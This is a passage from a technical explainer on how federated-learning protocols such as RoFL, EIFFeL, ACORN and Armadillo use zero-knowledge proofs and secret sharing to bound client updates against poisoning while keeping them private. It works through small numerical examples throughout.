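where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If k is small compared with ℓ, this is close to (1 − M/ℓ)ᵏ. Lycklama and colleagues assume that an attack needs at least 0.5% of the entries to exceed the bound, and accept a miss probability of 10⁻⁸. Solving 0.995ᵏ = 10⁻⁸ gives k ≈ 3,700. The required number hardly depends on the size of the model, so the saving grows with it. For an update with 262,144 entries, 3,700 checks cover about 1.4%.

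| Entries over the bound | Chance that 3,700 checks catch the client |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 500 | 99.9% |
| 1,311 (0.5%) | all but about 10⁻⁸ |

### How many oversized entries does an attacker need?

Ordinary scaling attacks exceed the bound in most entries of the update. Lycklama and colleagues examined an attack in which a single client tries to make a digit recogniser read sevens as ones. With an L∞ bound of 0.01, 81.8% of the entries in the malicious update were too large, compared with 0.87% in an honest update. Even the honest figure is above the 0.5% that the server's calculation assumes for attackers, so an honest client that forgot to clip its update would almost certainly fail too.

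An adaptive attacker would try to succeed with fewer entries above the bound. The researchers simulated this with a top-K attack, in which the attacker crafts an update as usual, then scales up the largest K percent of entries and clips the rest to the bound. The attacker's goal was to make an image classifier with about 273,000 parameters label green cars as birds. The attack always worked when K was 10% or more, succeeded less than half the time at 5%, and never worked at 2% or below. The attack on the digit recogniser needed a smaller K, but still more than 2%. The assumed 0.5% therefore leaves at least a fourfold margin against this attacker.

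*zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) describes a different system, designed to stop attackers from ruining a model's accuracy. The server sorts the clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group, and finds the median of these averages for every entry. Each client then proves that a random selection of its own entries are close to the corresponding medians. Bell and colleagues object that checking only some entries isn't sufficient in federated learning, because an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few entries by a large amount.

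zPROBE is more exposed to this objection than RoFL, because it uses far fewer checks. Ghodsi and colleagues argue that attackers have a reason to alter a large share of the entries, since this does more damage, and they aim for a detection rate of 99.5%. If the attacker alters 10% of the entries, 51 checks are enough, and if it alters 30%, 15 are. But 51 checks would catch an attacker that alters 0.5% of the entries only about 23% of the time. zPROBE also uses sampling to check whether clients computed their masked values correctly. On the entries it doesn't sample, a client can add an amount of its choice through the mask, as C did with its 71.

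RoFL's sampling skips only range proofs, and the server still checks the masks on every entry. But an update with a few very large entries can pass, and even one such entry can do harm. The last layer of an image classifier typically computes a score for each class and adds a constant to it. If a client raises the constant for "bird" far enough, the model will label every picture a bird. This changes only one entry, which 3,700 checks would miss 98.6% of the time. The client could expect to get about 70 such updates accepted before the server caught one.

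The server can only decode totals within the range it searches, which limits how large an unchecked entry can be. If it searches all 32-bit totals and honest entries have 8 bits, an entry could still be millions of times too large. The server could search only the totals that honest clients could produce, which would limit an oversized entry to roughly the bound times the number of clients, but that still allows as much scaling as model replacement needs.

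The objection and the experiments are about different attacks. The server would notice a model that labels everything a bird, and could go back to an earlier version. A backdoor has to leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact, and the top-K results suggest that attackers can't easily fit one into a small number of entries. These results aren't conclusive, because the simulated attacker picked its entries by size after crafting the update. An attacker that trained from the start to concentrate the backdoor in a few entries might need fewer. Sampling seems a reasonable way to save work against the backdoor attacks that researchers have tried, but a server has to check every entry to be sure that the bound holds for all of them.

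### Why the shortcut fails for L2

With an L2 bound, an attacker can defeat the whole test with one unchecked entry by making the sum of squares wrap around. In the earlier example, which works modulo 97 and limits the sum of squares to 2, the squares of the update (1, 1, 1, 1, 17) add up to 293, which is 2 modulo 97. The sum passes, and so does every entry except the last. If the server happens not to check that entry, it accepts an update that is far too long.

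RoFL checks every entry when it enforces an L2 bound, because an attacker could exploit a check of only a sample. In an update with 262,144 entries, an attacker could set nearly all of them just below the bound B, making the update about 512 times (the square root of 262,144) as long as allowed. One enormous entry could then make the sum of squares wrap around into the allowed range, and a random check of 3,700 entries would miss that entry 98.6% of the time. If the attacker acted alone, the entry would be too large for the server to decode the corresponding total. But two colluding clients could send the same poisoned update with opposite signs on that entry, so that it cancels in the sum.

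RoFL saves work by having each client send an update with fewer numbers. The server fixes a random matrix P at the start, and clients train only a short vector v, from which everyone computes the full model as the initial parameters plus P·v. Lycklama and colleagues choose P so that P·v always has the same Euclidean norm as v, so a bound on the norm of v also bounds the norm of the full update. For the image classifier with 273,000 parameters, the clients trained and proved statements about only 40,000 numbers. The model's accuracy fell from 85% to 82% because training could no longer adjust all its parameters freely.

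A later system, RiseFL, makes random checks work for L2 bounds by sampling directions instead of entries. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, have the client commit to its update u first. The server and the client then generate k random vectors a₁, …, a_k, whose entries follow a normal distribution. For each of them the client computes the inner product ⟨a, u⟩, which means that it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It proves that

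⟨a₁, u⟩² + … + ⟨a_k, u⟩² ≤ B²·γ.

Every inner product involves all the entries of u, so a single huge entry affects all of them. On average, the sum on the left is k times the squared length of u. The sum divided by that squared length follows a chi-square distribution, so the designers can calculate how often an update of any given length will pass. They set γ high enough that an honest update fails with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸.

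RiseFL's random check enforces the norm bound only approximately. With 1,000 random vectors, the number used in its benchmarks, the chi-square distribution implies that an update 1.3 times the bound still passes about half the time. At 1.5 times the bound, it passes roughly once in a billion attempts. An attacker thus gains perhaps a third more influence than an exact check would allow. The squares of the inner products could also wrap around, so the client must prove that each inner product is small, but this takes 1,000 range proofs instead of one per entry. Zhu and colleagues note that their method has difficulty with tests that need a strict check on each entry.

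### Starting the next round before the proofs are checked

The server has to verify every client's proofs in each round, and the clients would normally wait until it finishes. Lycklama and colleagues let the next round begin during verification, which they call optimistic continuation. The server adds up the updates, decodes the total and sends out the new model, then verifies that round's proofs while the clients train on the new model. This made training 18% and 39% faster in two of their test tasks.

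If a proof fails verification, the server aborts the new round and goes back to the earlier model. It can't subtract the offending update, because it knows only the sum of the updates. If it verified the proofs before unmasking, it could leave that client out of the sum and keep the rest of the round.

Training on an unverified model also creates a privacy risk. A malicious client may have replaced the global model with one designed to make the other clients' updates reveal their training data. Honest clients can't detect this, so they train on the model and send their commitments as usual. RoFL's server therefore waits until it has verified all the proofs from one round before it starts unmasking the next round's total. If a proof fails, the server never obtains the masks needed to decode that total, so the updates computed on the suspect model stay hidden.

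The method helps only if proofs rarely fail, as Lycklama and colleagues expect. When a proof fails, the server loses the round that contained it and the one it had already started. An attacker could slow training by submitting false proofs, but the server flags every client it catches, so the attacker would need a new client each time.

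## How does EIFFeL run other robustness tests?

RoFL's optimisations work only for range proofs, so it suits norm bounds but few other tests. A norm bound can't distinguish the honest update (3, −4) from its reversal (−3, 4). A server with a small, clean dataset of its own could train on it to get a reference update v, then reject any update that is too far from v. EIFFeL can enforce this test without revealing the updates to the server, along with any other test that the server can write as an arithmetic circuit with public parameters. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried it with four tests.

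### Writing a test as a circuit

An arithmetic circuit is a calculation that uses only addition and multiplication, modulo a prime. The parameters of the distance test are the reference v and the largest permitted distance ρ, and both are public. A circuit can't take square roots directly, so it compares the squared distance with ρ². With v = (2, −2) and ρ² = 7, an update (u₁, u₂) passes if

(u₁ − 2)² + (u₂ + 2)² ≤ 7.

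The honest update (3, −4) differs from v by 1 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 5, so the update passes. The reversed update (−3, 4) differs from v by −5 and 6. Those squares add up to 61, so it fails.

A circuit can't check the "≤" directly because it has no operation for comparing two numbers. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues don't specify how EIFFeL handles this. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), the system from which EIFFeL takes its proofs, uses binary digits, much like RoFL's range proofs. The client includes three secret digits in its input, and the circuit calculates four values that are all zero only if each digit is 0 or 1 and the digits represent the squared distance.

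The honest client writes its squared distance, 5, as the binary digits 1, 0, 1. No three binary digits represent 61. If the limit were 6 instead of 7, the client would also have to write 6 minus the squared distance in binary digits, which it can't do if the result is negative.

The server multiplies each of the four values by a random number and checks that the results add up to zero, so it doesn't need to look at each value separately. If any of the four isn't zero, the check almost certainly fails. The server can combine several tests in the same way and require an update to pass them all.

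As with RoFL, the squares can wrap around, so an update very far from v can pass the test. *PINE* (2023), a protocol for checking the length of vectors that a client has split among several servers, avoids this by also checking that the entries are small. A circuit could do the same using binary digits, with one multiplication per digit of every entry. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues don't describe such a check, and in their benchmarks they assume a circuit with only about four gates per entry, which is too few to check 8-bit entries this way. In their 56-bit number system, an update's squared length wraps around only if the update is at least about 270 million units long, but nothing in the protocol stops a client from sending one that long.

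The circuit takes only one client's update as input, so it can't compare clients with one another. This rules out defences that discard the updates farthest from the rest. BREA, an earlier system that makes such comparisons, reveals the distance between every pair of updates.

### Checking all the multiplications at once

Prio collects statistics, such as the average speed of a group of cars, through a few servers. Each client splits its number into random parts that add up to it and sends one part to each server. To add two split numbers, or multiply one by a public constant, each server does the same operation on its own parts. Multiplying two split numbers is harder, because the servers can't get the product by each multiplying its own two parts and then adding the results.

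Prio's clients therefore calculate all the products themselves and send the servers parts of the results. They also send a proof that the results are correct, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call a secret-shared non-interactive proof, or SNIP. The proof works as follows for the two squares in the distance test, which are gates 1 and 2 of the circuit.

1. The client finds the simplest polynomial f that gives the left-hand input of each gate, so f(1) = 1 and f(2) = −2. This is f(t) = 4 − 3t. It does the same for the right-hand inputs. Squaring multiplies a number by itself, so g is the same as f.
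2. It multiplies them to get h(t) = 9t² − 24t + 16. Then h(1) = 1 and h(2) = 4, which are the outputs of the two gates. It splits the coefficients of h among the servers.
3. Each server works out its own parts of f and g. It can calculate its parts of the inputs from its parts of the update. Where a gate takes the output of an earlier gate as an input, the server uses the value from h.
4. The servers pick a random number r and check that f(r) × g(r) = h(r). If r is 5, both sides are 121.

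Suppose a client sends the reversed update (−3, 4) and claims that the squares are still 1 and 4. The servers derive f from the real differences, −5 and 6, and get 11t − 16. Modulo 97, the square of this polynomial agrees with the client's h only when r is 43 or 50, so the false claim passes with probability 2/97. With M multiplications in the circuit, f and g have degree M − 1 and their product has degree 2M − 2. Two different polynomials of that degree can agree at no more than 2M − 2 points, and EIFFeL's soundness error comes from these points of agreement.

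To check the result at r, the servers still have to multiply f(r) by g(r) without revealing either. They use a technique due to the cryptographer Donald Beaver. The client splits two random numbers a and b among the servers in advance, together with their product c. The servers reveal only the differences d = f(r) − a and e = g(r) − b, which look random, and use the identity

f(r) × g(r) = de + db + ea + c.

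With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 6, the differences are −13 and −14, and the right-hand side is 182 − 39 − 28 + 6 = 121. Since d and e are now public, each server can calculate its part of this sum on its own. The servers therefore need only one joint multiplication to check the whole circuit, however many gates it has.

A dishonest client could supply a c that isn't the product of a and b, which shifts the result by a fixed amount. The servers therefore check that

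λ = r × (f(r) × g(r) − h(r))

is zero. If h is wrong, λ varies with r, and a shift that the client chose before it knew r will almost never cancel it. The full version also passes f and g through random values at t = 0, so that f(r) and g(r) reveal nothing about the inputs. With both changes, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's bound on the soundness error is 2M + 1 divided by the size of the number system, which makes no practical difference.

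### Clients in place of servers

Prio keeps data private if at least one of its servers is honest, but it guarantees a correct result only if all of them are. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider a second, independent server unrealistic for federated learning. For example, if Meta wanted to train a model on its users' data, another company would have to do as much computation as Meta for a model it has no use for. EIFFeL instead uses one server and has the clients verify one another's proofs.

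Some of these clients may lie. If EIFFeL split numbers the way Prio does, one false part would change the sum, and nobody could tell which part was false. EIFFeL instead uses Shamir's secret sharing, which secure aggregation protocols also use to protect the clients' keys. To share the number 5, a client picks a random line that passes through 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x. Client 1 gets the line's value at x = 1, which is 8, client 2 gets 11, and client 3 gets 14. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the 5. One share alone reveals nothing, because for every possible secret there is a line that passes through both that secret and the share.

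If up to m clients may pool their shares, the client uses a random polynomial of degree m, so reconstructing the secret takes m + 1 shares. Adding two clients' polynomials adds their secrets, so the verifiers can do the same calculations on these shares as Prio's servers do on theirs. *PriRoAgg* (2024) later adapted the proof to a more general form of Shamir's scheme.

### The four rounds

The clients and the server communicate through a public bulletin board, a log that everyone can read and nobody can alter. Each training iteration takes four rounds of messages.

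1. Every client publishes a public key, and the server publishes the test. Each pair of clients derives a secret encryption key from the public keys.
2. Each client splits every entry of its update into shares, one for each client including itself. It also constructs its proof and splits that among the others. It posts the shares on the board, encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read them.
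3. The clients check that their shares are consistent. The server then announces r, and each client calculates its shares of two numbers for everyone else's proof: the output of the circuit and λ. It posts these shares, and the server reconstructs both numbers for every client. It rejects any client whose λ isn't zero or whose circuit has the wrong output, and publishes a list of the rejected clients.
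4. Each remaining client adds up its shares of the accepted updates and sends the server the result. The server reconstructs the total.

In the last round, the clients remove a bad update by leaving its shares out of their sums. Suppose A shares the entry 5 with the line 5 + 3x, B shares 12 with 12 + 9x, and C shares 24 with 24 + 7x. If the server rejects C, client 4 adds only its shares from A and B, 17 and 48, to get 65. This is the value at x = 4 of the line 17 + 12x, whose value at x = 0 is 17, the total of A's and B's entries. The server has no masks to cancel for C's update, so it doesn't need to abort the round.

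A malicious client could also send shares that don't lie on a single polynomial, which would leave the verifiers with no definite number to check. Each client therefore posts a check string, a public number g raised to the power of each coefficient. For the line 5 + 3x, it posts g⁵ and g³. Client 2, which received the share 11, checks that g¹¹ equals g⁵ × (g³)².

If the check fails, client 2 flags the sender, but either of them could be lying. When more than m clients flag the same sender, at least one of them is honest, so the server excludes the sender. It also excludes any client that flags more than m others. If neither count exceeds m, the accused client must publish the disputed share. If that share passes the check, the accuser must use it, and if it fails, the server excludes the accused. Honest clients never flag one another, so these disputes reveal at most the m shares of an honest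 client's update that malicious clients already held.

As described, however, EIFFeL would reveal the honest updates, because its check strings contain g⁵ without the random factor of a Pedersen commitment. Anyone can compute g⁰, g¹, g² and so on until one matches. If entries have 16 bits, a table of 65,536 powers is enough to read every entry of every update. The privacy proof relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, which isn't true for such small numbers. Adding a random factor to the check strings, as later schemes of this kind do, should fix this but add some overhead. Zhu and colleagues use the same check strings in RiseFL, but only to share the random number that hides a Pedersen commitment, which nobody could find by trial and error.

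### Why fewer than a third may be malicious

In the third round, malicious clients can post false shares to get a good update rejected or a bad one accepted. The server can still reconstruct the right number, because the honest shares all lie on one low-degree polynomial. Reed–Solomon codes use the same principle to correct errors in stored or transmitted data.

Suppose 32 of 100 clients are malicious. The shares come from polynomials of degree 32, so 32 colluding clients learn nothing. The other 99 clients check each honest client's proof, and the 67 honest ones among them post correct shares. The 32 malicious clients can post false shares to try to make the server accept a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 32 agree at no more than 32 points, so a false one matches at most 32 honest shares. Even with the 32 false shares, it matches at most 64, fewer than the 67 on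 the true polynomial.

With 33 malicious clients, the polynomials have degree 33 and only 66 shares are correct. A false polynomial could pass through 33 honest shares and 33 false ones, for the same total of 66, and the server couldn't tell which polynomial was right. In general, with n clients of which m are malicious, the n − 1 − m honest shares must outnumber the 2m shares that a false polynomial can match, so n − 1 must be greater than 3m. A client that posts nothing does half as much harm as one that posts a false share, because it removes a correct share without adding a false one.

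Efficient decoding algorithms let the server recover the polynomial without trying every possibility. If the number of malicious clients is small, it can use a simpler method. With 100 clients, at most 8 of them malicious, the server can form ten random groups of nine and reconstruct a polynomial from each group's shares. At least two groups contain no malicious clients, so their polynomials match. The malicious clients could defeat this method only by making two groups agree on a false polynomial, which is very unlikely because they don't know who is in which group.

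If fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious, the verifiers can also work without Beaver's technique. Each verifier multiplies its shares of f(r) and g(r) to get a share of the product, but this share lies on a polynomial of degree 2m. A false polynomial can then match 2m honest shares plus m false ones, so n − 1 must be greater than 4m. With 100 clients, this method tolerates 24 malicious ones instead of 32, but it saves a round of messages.

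Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say that when between a third and a half of the clients are malicious, EIFFeL can detect bad updates but not remove them. RiseFL can remove them as long as a majority of clients are honest. Its server verifies the norm proofs itself and needs the clients' shares only to recover the sum of the random numbers in the commitments. The check strings can be combined in the same way as the shares, so the server can identify and discard false sums. It then needs only m + 1 correct sums, which an honest majority always provides.

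### What the server can and can't do

EIFFeL's privacy guarantee covers a malicious server that colludes with up to m clients. The server holds no shares itself, so together they have only m shares of each honest client's update, one too few to reconstruct it. Clients also register their identities in advance, so the server can't invent extra clients to collect more shares.

A malicious server might also try to exclude an honest client so that the total covers fewer people. Everyone posts their shares of the proof results on the board, so the excluded client can show that these shares decode to a valid proof. The other clients then abort before they send the server any sums. The server can therefore stop training, but it can't drop an honest client that has passed the test without the others finding out.

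Nothing prevents the server from accepting a bad update. It could leave a rejected client off the list, or tell a favoured client the value of r in advance. A client that knew r could construct a false h that equals f × g at that point. The proof is therefore sound only if the server chooses r at random and keeps it secret until the clients have posted their shares. EIFFeL's integrity condition already assumes that the server is honest in this respect, and RiseFL assumes the same.

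### Are projected updates tested or added up?

Every client sends shares of every entry to every other client, which is impractical for large models, so EIFFeL uses random projection to reduce the number of entries. In a simple version, the client randomly keeps or flips the sign of each entry of its update and adds up the results. For the update (3, −4), the sum is 1, −1, 7 or −7. The square of the sum is 1 or 49, and on average 25, the squared length of the update. One sum gives a poor estimate, but the average square of a few thousand sums is usually close to the right value. A vector of these sums, suitably scaled, has about the same length as the update, however many entries the update has. The projection also approximately preserves distances and angles between updates, so the server can run its tests on the projected vectors. EIFFeL uses a faster variant of this method.

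The projection could be used only for the test. *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (2022) points out that projecting a secret-shared vector is easy, because it takes only additions and multiplications by public numbers. Clients could share their full updates, and the verifiers could project their shares, run the test on the short vectors, and add up the full-length shares. RiseFL similarly uses random vectors only to test the update's length, and the server adds up the commitments to all the entries.

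The amount of data that EIFFeL's clients send shows that they share only a projected vector, not the full update. For an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues project each update to 10,000 entries and report 132 MB of communication per client, the same as for an ordinary update with 10,000 entries. Sharing the full update would have taken about 27 times as much, or 3.6 GB. Since EIFFeL adds up the same shares that it tests, the total that the server gets must be projected too.

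However, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues never say this, and they don't explain how the server turns a total with 10,000 entries into changes to 273,000 parameters. Many different updates have the same projection, so the server can't recover the true total exactly. It could calculate a rough approximation, or the clients could train only a short vector from the start, as in RoFL. Either way, the model would learn less from each round than from full updates.

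The difference also matters for security. Suppose a system only tests the projection, and one of its sums is u₁ + u₂. The update (100, −100) makes that sum zero. With 273,000 entries and 10,000 sums, an attacker who knows all the signs in advance can find a very large update that makes every sum zero. RiseFL prevents this by drawing its random vectors after the client has committed to its update. A system that also aggregates the projected vectors doesn't have this problem, because whatever the projection removes never reaches the server.

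## How does ACORN shorten the proofs and exclude cheating clients?

RoFL's range proof is short, but its clients must also send a commitment to every entry of the update, and each commitment is much larger than the entry. An update with about a million 16-bit entries takes up 2 MB, but Bell and colleagues calculate that committing to each entry separately would take more than 33 MB. In ACORN, a client can commit to an update of any length with 256 bits. One version of the system, ACORN-detect, stops the round when a client cheats, while the other, ACORN-robust, removes the cheating client and continues.

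### One commitment for the whole update

The client uses a different public base for each entry in its update. Suppose arithmetic is modulo 23, the bases for the two entries are 2 and 13, and the base for the randomness is 3. To commit to the update (3, 1) with randomness 2, the client computes 2³ × 13¹ × 3² modulo 23 and publishes the result, 16. A longer update adds more factors to the product, but the result is still one number below 23.

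The server can multiply these commitments to get a commitment to the sum of the updates, but it can't recover the sum from the result. RoFL's server searches for one small exponent at a time, whereas ACORN's would have to find a million exponents from a single number. ACORN's clients therefore also send their updates under ordinary masks, and the server adds up the masked vectors. Each client commits to its update and to its total mask, and proves that its masked vector is the sum of the two.

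The proof system works modulo a prime of about 252 bits, and the masked vectors must use the same prime. Masking each 16-bit entry separately would waste most of that space, so ACORN packs several entries into one number. Suppose entries lie between 0 and 99 and there are at most ten clients. No total exceeds 990, so three decimal digits per entry are enough. One client packs (5, 12, 8) into 5,012,008 and another packs (7, 30, 1) into 7,030,001. The sum is 12,042,009, and the server reads the totals 12, 42 and 9 from it. With 500 clients and 16-bit entries, each total needs 25 bits, so ten entries fit into one number.

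Packing makes it harder to check the entries. The largest legitimate packed number in the example is 99,099,099, and 50,999,999 is smaller even though two of its entries are 999, well over the limit of 99. An oversized entry can also carry into the entry to its left, so (5, 1012, 8) packs into 6,012,008, just like (6, 12, 8). The client therefore has to prove that every entry was within bounds before packing, without a separate commitment to each.

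### An exact bound from a rough check

Suppose an entry x must lie between 0 and 7. (As in RoFL, adding a constant takes care of negative entries.) The client shows that it knows whole numbers u, v and w for which

(2x − 7)² + u² + v² + w² = 50.

The client must show that (2x − 7)² + u² + v² + w² = 50 for some integers u, v and w. Squares are never negative, so 2x − 7 must lie between −7 and 7, which puts x between 0 and 7. For x = 2, the client can use 9 + 36 + 4 + 1. For x = 9, the first square is 121, which is already more than 50. An honest client can always find u, v and w, because 50 − (2x − 7)² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and every positive integer with that remainder is a sum of three squares. If entries may range from 0 to t − 1, the client replaces 7 with t − 1 and 50 with (t − 1)² + 1.

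The proof system checks this equation only modulo its prime, so the sum of the squares can wrap around. For example, a client with x = 9 could choose 5, 1 and 0, so that the squares add up to 147, which equals 50 modulo 97. To prevent this, the client also has to prove that its numbers are too small to cause wrapping. This requires another range proof, but it can be very imprecise. With 16-bit entries, an honest client's numbers stay below about 2¹⁶, and wrapping is impossible for numbers below about 2¹²³.

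ACORN's rough check comes from *Practical Non-interactive Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing with Thousands of Parties* (Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky, 2022). Like RiseFL's norm test, the check uses random combinations of all the entries.

1. The client commits to the list of all its numbers, four for each entry of the update. It also commits to a short list of random masking numbers, typically 128 or 256 of them.
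2. A hash of these commitments determines a row of small random coefficients for each masking number.
3. For each row, the client multiplies its list by the coefficients, adds up the results, adds the masking number and publishes the total. If a total is large enough to reveal something about the list, the client starts again with new masking numbers.
4. The server checks that the totals are small, and the client proves that it calculated them correctly.

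Each coefficient is 0 half the time and otherwise −1 or 1. If one number in the list is enormous, a row's total can't be small both with and without that number, whatever the other terms add up to. Each row therefore exposes the client with a probability of at least one half, and the probability that 128 rows all fail to expose the client is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

The check is rough because many ordinary numbers can add up to a large total, so the server must leave a wide margin. For a million entries, a client could exceed the honest limit by a factor of about five million and still pass. Even then, its values would reach only about 2³⁸, which is too small to wrap around. Unlike RiseFL, ACORN uses the random check only to prevent wraparound, and the equation with the squares makes the bound exact.

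### Combining the equations

The client now has a million equations to prove. As in EIFFeL, the protocol uses random weights to combine them into one, and in ACORN the weights are powers of a single random challenge r. For example, if two equations with weights 1 and r are off by 3 and −3, the combined equation is off by 3 − 3r, which is zero only if r is 1. For a million entries, a false claim passes this step with probability about 2⁻²³⁰.

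A Bulletproof proves statements about the products of entries in two committed lists, so to prove a sum of squares, the client commits to the same list twice, using different bases. To show that both commitments contain the same numbers, the client multiplies z + s by z − s instead of squaring z, where z is a number in the list and s is a random challenge. If z is 5 in both commitments, the result is 25 − s², and the server can correct for the known s². If one commitment contains 5 and the other 4, the result is 20 − s − s². The client couldn't predict the extra −s, so the equation almost certainly fails.

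The equations for the random rows, the packing and the masking involve no products of secret numbers. The client gives these equations random weights too and adds them to the same statement. For an update with 262,144 entries, the Bulletproof for the combined statement has fewer than 50 elements, about as many as RoFL's range proof. ACORN saves bandwidth mainly because its commitments don't grow with the update, but the client still has to compute with every entry.

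### Limiting the length or the number of ones

To prove an L2 bound B, the client finds four squares that add up to B² minus the squared length of its update. This is always possible if the update is within the bound, because every non-negative integer is a sum of four squares. For the update (3, −4) and a bound of 6, the difference is 36 − 25 = 11, which is 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. For (8, 6), the difference is −64, which isn't a sum of squares. A rough check again rules out wraparound.

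This adds four numbers for the entire update, whereas the range proof adds three for each entry. However, ACORN's clients need the range proof even when the server only requires an L2 bound, because otherwise an oversized entry could overflow into neighbouring entries during packing.

Secure aggregation can also count, for example, how many phones have each of a million apps installed. Each client sends a list of zeros and ones, and the server may want to limit how many counts one client can affect. The client proves that each entry satisfies x(x − 1) = 0, which needs no u, v or w. It also proves that the entries add up to k, which adds no overhead. This requires exactly k entries to be 1, although Bell and colleagues introduce it as a check that at most k are. A system could permit fewer by giving each client k spare entries that the server ignores. The client would set as many of these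 to 1 as it needs to reach k.

### Proving together that the masks are right

As in RoFL, a client could still cheat by using a wrong mask, because the proofs so far show only that the masked vector contains the committed update and the committed mask. The server must also check that the committed masks add up to the total it removes at the end.

Proving how each client derived its mask would again take too much computation, so ACORN-detect has the clients prove jointly that the total is right. In this example, arithmetic is modulo 23 and exponents are modulo 11. Each client commits to its mask s with randomness r by publishing 2ˢ × 3ʳ. It also draws a random number k and sends 3ᵏ. The server then sends everyone the same challenge, 5, and each client answers with 5r + k.

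| Client | Mask s | r | Commitment | k | 3ᵏ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 18 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The server multiplies the commitments and gets 2. It learns from the unmasking step that the masks add up to 9, so it divides by 2⁹ to remove them and gets 8. If the masks are right, this is a power of 3 whose exponent is the sum of the clients' r values. The clients' answers add up to 10 and together form a Schnorr proof that they know this exponent. The server checks that 3¹⁰ equals 8⁵ × 4 × 12 × 6. Both sides leave a remainder of 8, so it accepts.

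If C had used a mask of 7, its commitment would have been 6, and the server would have been left with 16 instead of 8. The right-hand side of the check would then be 3, so the proof would fail. With full-size numbers, C couldn't change its answer to pass the check, because it would have to know which power of 3 equals 2. Each client sends only a few extra numbers for this proof, however long the update is. The server has to choose the challenge because no client sees all the messages that a hash would have to cover.

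Ma and colleagues found a flaw in how ACORN-detect fits this proof into the protocol. The server decides whose updates to count when it receives the masked vectors, but the clients answer the challenge later. If B loses its connection in between, the answers add up to 3 instead of 10, and the server aborts even though every client was honest. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a round and counting only clients that have also answered the challenge.

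### When does the server have to abort?

Like RoFL's mask check, ACORN-detect's joint proof can't identify which client used a wrong mask, so a malicious client can ruin every round it takes part in. Bell and colleagues assume 500 clients per round in their tests for federated learning. If 0.1% of all clients are malicious, about 39% of rounds include at least one malicious client. If 1% are malicious, more than 99% of rounds do, and training would practically stop.

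Whether RoFL also has to abort depends on how the client cheats. If a client's norm proof fails, the server can treat that client as a dropout before unmasking and have the others help remove its masks. The protocol has to abort only if the masks are wrong, but an attacker can always send a wrong mask. Lycklama and colleagues describe discarding updates that fail the check, while Roy Chowdhury and colleagues and Ma and colleagues say that the protocol has to abort.

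The same distinction applies to ACORN-detect. As specified, its server aborts if any proof fails. The server could instead exclude clients with bad norm proofs if it checked those proofs before announcing whose updates it would count, but it would still have no remedy for a wrong mask.

### How ACORN-robust finds the culprit

ACORN-robust checks the masks pair by pair. Each pair of neighbouring clients builds a shared secret from two random seeds, one from each client. Both clients then commit to the mask they share, and the two commitments must be identical. If they differ and one of the two clients is honest, the server can identify the cheater and exclude it. Two malicious neighbours could collude to pass this check, so clients have to commit to their seeds before they learn who their neighbours are.

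Clients also split their seeds into shares for their neighbours, and the server verifies these shares using check strings like EIFFeL's. If the masks don't cancel, the clients send the server small messages they stored earlier. The server looks for inconsistencies, excludes the clients responsible and repeats the process until the remaining masks cancel.

The number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. Ma and colleagues calculate that the protocol has a 90% chance of finishing within 9 rounds for 500 clients if 1% are malicious, and within 13 rounds for 1,000 clients if 10% are malicious. Extra rounds are a problem when phones are slow or lose their connection. If a protocol can tolerate losing 10% of its clients overall, it can lose 3.3% in each of 3 rounds, but only 0.8% in each of 13. With more rounds, the server therefore has to wait longer for slow clients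 in each one.

### How Armadillo manages with three rounds

ACORN-robust needs so many rounds because each client's mask depends on other clients. In Armadillo, each client instead encrypts its long update with a short, independent key, and the server needs only the sum of the keys to decrypt the sum of the updates.

The encryption scheme, due to the computer scientist Oded Regev, works like this in a small example modulo 10,000. The numbers 31 and 47 are public. To encrypt the entry 5 with the key (20, 50), client A calculates

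31 × 20 + 47 × 50 + 2 + 100 × 5 = 3,472,

where 2 is a small random error. B encrypts 12 with the key (70, 10) and an error of −1, and gets 3,839. The server adds the two ciphertexts to get 7,311. The keys add up to (90, 60), so it subtracts 31 × 90 + 47 × 60 = 5,610, which leaves 1,701. It rounds this to 1,700 and divides by 100 to get 17, the sum of the entries. The errors protect the keys. Without them, anyone who could guess a few entries of an update could find its key by solving ordinary linear equations.

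To add up the clients' keys, Armadillo uses a committee of clients called decryptors. Each client splits its key into shares for the decryptors. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a key consists of 256 numbers, regardless of the update's length. A single polynomial can encode all 256 as its values at x = 0, −1, −2 and so on, so each decryptor receives only one share from each client. The protocol takes three rounds.

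1. Each client sends the server its encrypted update and an encrypted share for each decryptor. It also proves that it encrypted the update correctly, that the update is within the norm bounds, and that the shares lie on one polynomial that contains its key. The server drops every client whose proofs fail.
2. The server forwards the shares. Each decryptor compares its shares with commitments that the clients sent along, and reports any that don't match.
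3. The server tells the decryptors which clients to exclude. Each decryptor adds up its shares from the remaining clients and sends the result to the server, which reconstructs the sum of the keys.

The server can exclude a client by leaving out its ciphertext and its shares, because no other client's ciphertext depends on them. But the decryptors must all exclude the same clients. Suppose client C sends a correct share to decryptor 1 and a false one to decryptor 2. If decryptor 1 includes C's share and decryptor 2 doesn't, their sums belong to different polynomials, and the server can't combine them.

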